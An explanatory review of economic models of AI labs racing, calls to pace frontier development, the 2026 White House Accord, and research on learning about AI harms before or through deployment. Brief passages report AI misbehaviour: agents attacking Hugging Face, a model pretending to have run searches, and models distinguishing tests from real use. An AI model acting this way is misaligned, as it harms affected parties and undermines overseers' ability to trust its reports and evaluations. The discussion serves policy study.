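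Tan proposes requiring the leader to post collateral before deploying and to forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader bears this cost, so it doesn't cancel out. If the winner takes everything, a liability of 2D delays deployment until it is worth the risk for the two players together. In the example, a liability of $200 billion delays deployment until the AI is worth $62.5 billion. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and sees liability as more practical for disasters that people would survive. Collateral of $100 billion would still raise the threshold from $12.5 billion to $37.5 billion.

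In the equations, a firm loses its collateral only if its AI turns out to be unsafe, while under the scheme Tan describes, any firm that deploys without a certificate loses it. Because that loss is certain, $40 billion would have the same effect as $200 billion does in the equations.

Sharing the prize works by making it less bad to come second. The share that closes the suicide region is

S = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

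or 40% in the example. This also makes deployment wait until the AI is worth $62.5 billion, but it leaves the players in a different position. With liability, a leader at that threshold still expects to lose $20 billion and deploys only because following is equally bad. With a 40% share for the follower, both expect to break even, and neither would be deploying out of fear of the other.

Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty that redistributes the gains from AGI. The share that must be redistributed approaches one half as the disaster gets worse, and at exactly one half a player always prefers to let the other pay for deployment. Tan welcomes some extra delay as a margin for error. Choi and colleagues show that delay can also be excessive, since firms may put off useful deployment to learn from a rival's experiments at no cost.

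Tan also considers letting rivals monitor each other. A leader that can confirm its rival is far behind has time for safety work. But a rival that sees the leader is nearly finished may rush out an unsafe system first, so Tan would combine monitoring with a shared prize.

### The value of a month

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster rivalry makes AI companies go. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company, or lab, divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. At any moment the hazard of a catastrophe is

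λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−K),

where F is the level of capability, F′ is how fast it is rising and K is accumulated safety knowledge. The term h is the danger of having models of that level in use, which builds up month by month. The term k is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each advance. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

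The total hazard over the takeoff period is H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down lets labs reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes the world to each level for longer. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in H from one more month of delay. At racing speed it is about 0.083, which would lower a 75% probability of catastrophe to about 73%.

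If one of three equal labs finished a month sooner, it would get its profits earlier, which is worth 0.25% to it, and improve its odds of winning the market, which is worth another 2.5%. If all three labs sped up by a month, the danger would rise by about 8.25%. One lab speeding up alone adds a third of that, or 2.75%, which equals its total gain, so it has no reason to go slower. If the three labs chose a speed together, they would weigh the full 8.25% against a gain of 0.25%, because nobody's odds improve when they all speed up. They would keep slowing down until another month of delay reduced the danger by only 0.25%.

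Gan expresses the racing lab's side of this calculation as

value of a month = Nr + κ(N − 1)p,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly the market rewards early arrival and p the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The 8.3% splits into 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality (each lab counts only its own share of the danger) and 7.5% for the contest.

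| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

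These figures assume that each lab devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research. If every lab raised that share to 25%, the probability would be 4.1% under a common rule and 53.6% in a race, because racing labs would respond by putting more into capability research.

The contest dominates the split of the 8.3%, but it has this effect only in combination with the hazard externality. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If labs first had to count all the danger from their own research, they would cut it to 3.1%, and the risk would fall to 33% with the contest still in place. Removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the gap. Gan reports both orders and their average, 65%.

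Gan's version of a credible commitment is less encouraging than the one from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57%, achieving 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Complete open source, where every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would also work much better than one lab acting alone. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their findings also reach foreign competitors. Safety audits, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, can reduce the danger in the model but don't remove the reward for speed.

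### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the estimate that strict safety rules could reduce the 75% to 40% are all judgments by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Gan assumes that these rules work like a 12-month pause, that half the hazard comes from having models in use and half from advancing them, that computing power doubles every six months, and that the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain. Gan also assumes that racing labs have a research share of 50%, then chooses κ to make 50% the best choice for each lab. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the remainder that the other two forces don't explain. It is an estimate of how strong the contest would have to be, and no one has measured whether it is that strong.

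This procedure fails for some inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes 50% the best choice, because time spent at each dangerous level then matters so much that hurrying through can reduce the risk. Labs still race in these cases if κ stays at its baseline value, but not at the assumed speed. The procedure also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give a median probability of 5% to 10%, but they weren't asked to assume an all-out race, which should raise the figure. If the probability at full speed is 25%, the procedure works, but the common rule lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the contest explains less than half of that reduction on average.

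The 69-month figure also depends on computing power growing regardless of how labs use it. Labs that devote 0.06% of their computing power to capability research finish only because the total grows nearly 3,000-fold over that time. Investors seem unlikely to pay for that much growth while the technology barely advances. The version of the rule that allows at most 12 months of delay is easier to imagine, but it leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

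### What the models take for granted

The winner gains in all these models, but by very different amounts. In Tan's model, the follower gets almost nothing. In Gan's baseline, a lab a full year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. If the market in Gan's model rewarded early arrival half as strongly, racing labs would use 8% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, and the probability of catastrophe would drop to 49%. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

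The gain from being first to sell an ordinary agent may well be small. A customer that can replace its payment agent next month gives the first seller little more than a month's income. A lead would last longer if agents helped their developer build the next generation. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate makes this plausible, but rivals also have agents, so the lead grows only if those agents help the rivals less.

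The models also mostly assume that rivals are alike. When rivals differ, the least careful one may decide the outcome. In Polborn's model, only the player who values victory most determines which levels of restraint can last. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk igniting the atmosphere. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million. Under the model, his initial refusal to take the risk would have protected nobody unless the Germans also refused.

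A large gap in ability between rivals can make a race less dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies rival states that can use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the state that is behind is not very capable, or not very hostile, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. A hostile state that is only a little behind will cut corners on safety, and the danger falls if it catches up, so evenly matched rivals are not always the worst case.

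Tan's result holds only if the harm falls equally on everyone, which fits a global catastrophe better than most accidents with agents. When Knight Capital's program lost $460 million, the loss fell on Knight, and its competitors went on trading. In Tan's model, such a loss is a private liability, which makes a firm wait. The cancellation argument is therefore strongest for unprecedented disasters and weak for the errors a company can expect from a payment agent. Companies may still fail to prevent those errors if the losses fall on outsiders.

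Finally, the models assume that developing AI faster makes it less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states outright that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. As evidence that companies trade safety for speed, Tan points to the resignations of safety researchers in 2024 and to OpenAI's decision that May to disband the team responsible for controlling very advanced AI. Such decisions suggest what OpenAI prioritized, but they don't show how much time it saved.

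The trade-off also depends on safety researchers learning something useful while everyone waits. In Gan's baseline, they learn at the same rate whether the models they study are weak or strong. If they learned nothing, waiting longer would only prolong the danger, and even labs that followed a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

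## The case that self-interested firms can hold back

Suppose two AI firms have equally good models, and each can pause development at any time. If both go at full speed, safety research falls behind and they risk a disaster that would end both businesses. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without a government forcing them to.

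In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Its capability A is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit of capability is a year of development at full speed. Safety research and institutions can cope with capability up to a threshold, which rises by g units a year, where g is between 0 and 1. If g = 0.5, a year of safety work makes another half-year of full-speed development safe. No danger arises while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, there is a hazard λ, which may grow as the firm gets further above the threshold. The hazard continues even if both firms pause, because the models they have already deployed are still dangerous.

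Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profit at the rate

e^(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_j is its rival's capability. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing, so the threat to future profits is their only reason to slow down.

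Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses how far past the threshold to go before it stops to wait. Either pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could earn more by deviating from it while the other firm does not.

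### How much danger makes pacing pay

The simplest case has the same hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. If two level firms stand at the threshold and discount the future at rate r, each dollar of current annual profit makes a firm worth

Pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

Racing: 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

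λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Suppose g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.04, so profits grow by 4% a year when both firms race and by 2% when both pace. Racing adds 2 percentage points of growth, and pacing is better for both firms once the hazard reaches 2% a year.

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's progress goes on cutting into its profit. A leader at the threshold that paces for a short time, while its rival races, avoids the hazard λ but loses growth of (1 − g)α. It gains from doing this only if λ is greater than (1 − g)α. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, this second cutoff is 5% a year. The two cutoffs separate three regions, shown here for a discount rate of 10%:

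| Hazard above the threshold | Value if both race (years of current profit) | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 3% a year | 11.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 6% a year | 8.3 | 12.5 | Pacing only |

At 1%, a promise to pace forever can't last, because either firm can secure at least the racing value by breaking away, whatever its rival does. Some partial restraint might survive, because Fudenberg and Koh can rule out everything except permanent racing only if firms also discount the future heavily, at more than 33% a year in this example.

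At 3%, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which a firm has a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If both firms are already pacing, each can deter the other from breaking away by threatening to race forever. The threat is believable because permanent racing by both firms is also an equilibrium. At 6%, it no longer is, since a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

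These results assume that firms start at the threshold. Firms already above it would remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up, and may decide that the wait is too long. In the 3% example, they would wait at most 2.6 years. If they are more than 1.3 years of full-speed development past the threshold, they do better to race forever. If AI is already far ahead of what safety research can handle, the model therefore gives little reason to expect firms to hold back.

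Firms give up less by holding back when safety research is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.4% and 1%. When the hazard is constant, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs, because r drops out of the comparison. If the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the most dangerous years at the end of a long race.

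The 2% cutoff also depends heavily on how much firms gain by racing. If racing made profits grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, the cutoff would be 20% a year, and AI investors are hoping for something closer to 40%. Any such cutoff also reflects only the firms' own losses. At a hazard of 1.9% a year, the firms in the example would race, even though the chance of a disaster within twenty years would be 32%. Cooperation between firms can be dangerous too. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns going past the threshold than by pacing.

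### Whether a pause lowers the danger

The players in Tan's model also share the disaster equally, but its size doesn't restrain them, because each compares deploying now with letting the other deploy now. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can end up in the same position. Suppose two equally advanced firms are at the threshold, and the hazard above it is 3%. If one firm stops and its rival continues, the rival's model crosses the threshold and both firms still face the 3% hazard. Stopping therefore doesn't reduce the first firm's risk and only lowers its profit. But if the rival will stay at the threshold for as long as the first firm does, stopping there removes the danger completely.

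The two models therefore differ more in what a firm can expect from its rival than in how selfish firms are. In Tan's model, deployment is a single, irreversible act. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms build capability gradually, watch each other and respond. The hazard in their model depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader can also reduce it alone until its rival catches up. After that, the leader's restraint helps only if the rival stops too.

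As Tan summarises it, the simpler condition from Abraham, Kavner and Moon is that misaligned AGI must cost a firm more than the firm gains by moving first. In the earlier example, two firms earn $3 billion each if both take their time and $1 billion each if both rush. If only one rushes, it earns $4 billion and the other earns nothing, so rushing alone gains a firm $1 billion. If any rushing also costs each firm an expected $1.5 billion from misaligned AI, the firm that rushes alone is left with $2.5 billion. That is less than the $3 billion it would earn if both waited, so neither firm wants to be the first to rush.

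A firm that expects its rival to rush still has to rush, because it would lose $0.5 billion by rushing and $1.5 billion by waiting. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and it has two stable outcomes, one better for everyone than the other, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. If developers are already racing, as Tan objects, they are in the worse outcome. Each firm would then slow down only if it believed the others would too.

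### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to back work with other countries on the tools that pacing AI would require. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer. He argued that a delay in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. But he thought that by 2026, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

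Amodei doesn't mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
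- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Other AI leaders soon voiced support, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Fudenberg and Koh name Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Such statements are easy to make, but they can still help in a coordination game, because a firm that expects the others to keep their word has no reason to break its own. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the statements don't help, since every firm gains by breaking its promise.

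Anthropic has since delayed the start of pretraining, the first, general stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said the main purpose was to gain time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a greater sacrifice than any endorsement, so it is better evidence of willingness to pace development. But a company also has ordinary business reasons to protect a valuable model from theft, and we can't tell from one company's delay whether its rivals will stop when they catch up.

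Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way self-interest might favour caution. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This "Race to the Top" is plausible for things applicants can see, such as whether a company publishes its risk analyses. It seems less likely to make companies slow down, since one that does may lose the researchers who most want to work on the strongest models. Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence over others when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

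### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of oversight, which Gan describes from the official text:

1. Controls inside the company that track what its models can do and whether they act as intended, for example where a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical threats.
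2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. They say they are "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Its text suggests that turning the four layers into law may make sense later. It doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI or require companies to publish the audit results.

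Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Gan concludes that the accord can make AI safer but won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Labs may even use some of the extra safety to go faster. If the audits made safety research 25% more productive and labs didn't speed up, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's baseline would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability would fall only to 66%. Making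 the four layers compulsory wouldn't change this, since each lab would still choose its own speed.

Gan also concludes that a voluntary promise to go slower would not hold. This is less certain, because in Gan's model each lab picks one research share for the whole period and can't react if a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react, and fear of that reaction keeps them pacing when the hazard is between the two cutoffs. Gan accepts that strategies that change over time and leads that rivals can observe might alter the result. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, the external auditor could be the most useful layer of the accord, provided that rivals learned what it found.

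### Cheating in secret

A threat to race in response works only if firms notice when a rival starts racing. AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell, and those models may stay hidden for months. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a new capability becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a lag of L years. A firm can then race in secret for L years and build a lead of (1 − g)L. Once its rival finds out and starts racing too, both move at full speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

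The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the numbers used above, it is 4.8 years at a hazard of 3%, 2.2 years at 2.5% and five months at 2.1%. The limit is shorter in an industry that moves faster. If every yearly rate in the 3% example were ten times as high, the limit would fall from 4.8 years to about six months. Below the lower cutoff, pacing cannot survive any lag, however short. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag, because racing adds more danger than it is worth even if the rival never finds out.

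Fudenberg and Koh reply that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedded evaluators such as METR, which would shorten or remove the lag. This gives Amodei's first step a commercial purpose as well as a safety one, since a firm that lets outsiders see its progress reassures rivals that they can go slower. But evaluators at Anthropic tell Anthropic nothing about OpenAI or Google. For the threat to work in both directions, the other companies need evaluators too, and Amodei wants governments to require them.

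Secrecy may also be more dangerous than the model assumes. In the model, a capability earns nothing and harms nobody until a firm deploys it, whereas Amodei worries about companies using new AI models privately to build stronger ones. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving capabilities. If the company trained such a model every three months, it would do that research without its newest model about 15% of the time. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

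Even if firms could see each other's capabilities perfectly, they would still have to agree on how much capability is safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is above it. In the example, if one firm believed the hazard was 3% and the other believed it was 1%, the second would race and pacing would collapse. The model also assumes that safety research keeps advancing while firms wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If safety research stalled and the threshold didn't rise at all, pacing along it would mean never developing stronger AI.

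### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Fudenberg and Koh mention critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar concern about Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row, was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all.

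Amodei's first essay gives this objection some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that slows every company equally leaves the leader in front. Gan similarly argues that a common rule preserves the order in which labs would arrive. Amodei replies that Anthropic has many times given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead to act on its mission.

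Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests a better reply, which doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. The firms in the model care only about profit, and pacing still reduces the danger. Pacing also puts the leader's advantage at risk, because the firm behind is free to race until it catches up. A rule built on the same principle would restrict only companies at the frontier, which would help challengers. Requiring expensive audits and licences for every developer would hurt them. However, the model has only two firms and no newcomers, so it can't show how pacing would affect a start-up.

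Agreements between competitors also raise legal problems. According to Gan, even the accord's planned regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, although they are about safety. Under US guidance, qualifying joint research and standard-setting are judged by their actual effects on competition. Gan thinks there is a case for treating agreements on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but says the model doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

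Amodei doesn't rely on self-interest alone either. His November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also include a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and requirements for pacing more generally. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but pacing would work there only if each country could find out what the other was building.

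## Whether risks are learned by waiting or by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption depends on society learning about the dangers while it waits. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan who modelled the race between AI labs) replies that people discover many harms only by using the technology.

### Adopting one sector at a time

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Society's estimate of the probability that a disaster will come starts at μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year, so μ falls with each year that passes without one.

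When a disaster comes, a sector using the new technology suffers damage equal to δ times the technology's output, so a more productive technology does more damage. For example, a system that writes better prose also writes better disinformation. With probability η, the sector can't switch back to the old technology.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

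Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_O and Q_N are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from switching. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by the resulting loss. The sector would lose all the future output of the old technology and suffer future damage greater than the new technology's output.

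Suppose a sector produces $100 billion a year with the old technology and could produce $120 billion with the new one. Suppose also that damage would be twice output and that μ has fallen to 5.3%. Acemoglu and Lensman use λ = 5%, η = 50%, ρ = 4% and g_O = 2%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, the loss would be worth $13.6 trillion today. The chance of suffering it this year is 0.13%, so the expected loss is $18 billion. This is less than the $20 billion gain, so the sector should switch.

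If the technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, the loss rises to $65 trillion and the expected loss to $86 billion, so the sector should wait. Faster growth doesn't increase this year's gain, and the technology keeps improving even if nobody uses it. By waiting a year, the sector therefore gives up only $20 billion and keeps nearly all the later benefits. If it can't switch back, the damage it suffers grows by 3.8% every year.

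Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the whole path with damages between one and five times output and an initial μ of 20%. Their formula gives these results as long as no disaster happens:

| Year | Belief that a disaster will come | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
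| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

The faster-growing technology gets its first users sooner because it pulls ahead of the old one sooner, but it takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the slower one. Caution explains only part of the slow start, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one and there is little to gain by switching. Faster growth calls for slower adoption only when damages are large, and it calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

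Firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they bear themselves. Suppose growth is 2.6% and the damage in the $100 billion sector would be three times output. The expected loss is then $29 billion, and the sector should wait. If firms bear only 1.7 times output, they expect to lose $15 billion and would switch at once, even without a rival. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, where firms bear the square root of the damage multiple, the slower technology reaches every sector about 13 years too early.

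A tax of $14 billion a year on using the technology would make the firms in this example wait. But a single tax for all sectors can fail because it can't change the order in which they adopt the technology. Disinformation, for example, may be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy, so the sector that should adopt last may want to adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting sectors where the damage would be low choose freely when to adopt, while barring the others from using the technology until a set date.

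### When only use reveals the harm

These results assume that people learn about the risks at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mainly for simplicity, though they think people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it.

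Learning by using the technology suits harms that depend on how people respond. A laboratory study can show that students cheat with a chatbot, but not how schools will change their exams in response, or whether students will then learn more or less. The same goes for the effects of AI on jobs and public debate. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, summarises the case for a pause as a case for learning about harms during it. If nobody can learn anything during a year-long pause, people lose a year of benefits and then face the same decision. Harm in real use may also give regulators stronger grounds to act than a laboratory result.

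Suppose that use is fully reversible, that the technology brings a benefit b in each of two periods, and that it may do damage d, which is larger than b. With a discount factor β, society should adopt the technology everywhere at once if

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb).

(The paper's conference draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from its payoffs.) With b = 10, d = 40 and β = 0.9, the limit is 39%. If people could learn nothing, it would be 25%. Between 25% and 39%, society expects to lose in the first period but should adopt anyway, because what it learns is worth more than the loss.

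Sam Altman has taken a similar view of AI's risks, saying that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn." *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes him as an example of how uncertain even developers are.

Gans's case for speed weakens when use is irreversible. Someone who thinks the technology is probably worth having should then adopt it more slowly, to avoid getting stuck with it if it turns out to be harmful. Even someone who thinks it probably isn't worth having may want to use it a little to find out whether it is.

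### How a design becomes hard to abandon

A choice of technology can become irreversible gradually. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) illustrates this with the history of nuclear power. After the Second World War, engineers could build civilian reactors that used either heavy water or ordinary "light" water. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, and private companies built on that work to generate electricity. Each improvement made the light-water design more attractive to the next buyer, and other designs fell behind, except in Canada, which kept heavy water. By the time safety fears grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, switching to another design had become very expensive.

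The alternative had missed decades of engineering, though nobody had prohibited it. This complicates the case for early use, because using a design reveals its faults but also makes it harder to replace. Gans's first paper suggests funding other AI designs while one dominates the market, so that regulators have something to switch to.

His later paper gives a reason to do the opposite. Suppose the leading design brings benefits of 10 and does harm of 15, so nobody should use it. If another round of research raises the benefits to 20 and the harm stays at 15, the design becomes worth using. It may then be better to "double down" on the harmful design than to start again with one whose harms nobody knows. But if harm grows in proportion to capability, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the same research raises the harm to 30, and the design is still not worth using.

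### When the best choice changes

A hypothetical country is deciding whether to let all its banks use payment agents. The agents would save $10 billion a year, but there is a 30% chance they have a flaw that would cause $40 billion of damage a year. The country considers the savings and damage over this year and the next ten, without discounting. One year of full use would certainly reveal any flaw. The banks could then undo some of their use, but the use they couldn't undo would keep losing money. Alternatively, the banks could test the agents this year and start using them next year if the tests found no flaw.

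| | Tests have a 10% chance of finding the flaw | Tests have a 90% chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Banks can undo 90% of their use | Use now: $59 billion. Wait: $55 billion. | Use now: $59 billion. Wait: $68 billion. |
| Banks can undo 10% of their use | Use now: −$13 billion. Wait: −$4 billion. | Use now: −$13 billion. Wait: $62 billion. |

When tests are poor and use is easy to undo, the country should start now, although it expects to lose $2 billion in the first year. When tests are good, waiting is the better plan, whether use is easy or hard to undo. When tests are poor and use is hard to undo, both plans lose money, and the country should not use the agents.

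A small trial might make the agents worth using in this last case. A tenth of the banks would use them for a year and could undo only 10% of that use. If the trial had a 90% chance of revealing the flaw, the plan would still be worth about $54 billion. If it had only a 10% chance, as Gans's assumption implies for a trial of this size, the country would be worse off than without agents.

Gans recommends small experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), along with changes that make adoption easier to reverse. Guerreiro and colleagues build their model around such trials. If κ is the number of users needed to learn about a risk with certainty, a trial with m users succeeds with probability (m/κ)^a, where a is less than 1. A trial with 1% of those users has a 10% chance of success when a = 0.5 and a 63% chance when a = 0.1.

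In April 2026, Anthropic began a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite it as evidence that companies will sometimes hold back a product to learn about its risks. They still expect developers to release too widely too soon, because developers bear only part of the harm and tend to be more optimistic than the public. Making developers pay for harm afterwards doesn't fully solve this, since optimistic developers expect to pay little. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator decide whether a product needs a trial, then use the results to decide whether to allow its full release.

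### What tests catch and miss

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how much a developer can learn before release. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply, had a new model write another, and compared how often it misbehaved with how often it did so after release. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, however, its estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming no change.

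Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, and engineers may be able to remove those differences.

Rare failures are harder to find. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. A second copy of GPT-5.2 sorted records of the model's behaviour and labelled at least 98.9% of the traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The simulated conversations looked much more like real ones.

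Agents are also difficult to test safely, because a realistic test needs real systems for them to act on. If an unreleased agent can send money or delete files during a test, the test itself can cause harm. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the responses of the agent's software tools. When the imitating model had access to past records and the relevant code, a model acting as judge mistook its responses for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

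These results support both sides. People can learn a good deal before a release, so Gans's extreme case, where they learn nothing without use, understates what testing can reveal. But the method replays conversations from earlier releases, and Williams and colleagues warn that it may miss failures that come from new abilities, which those conversations don't bring out.

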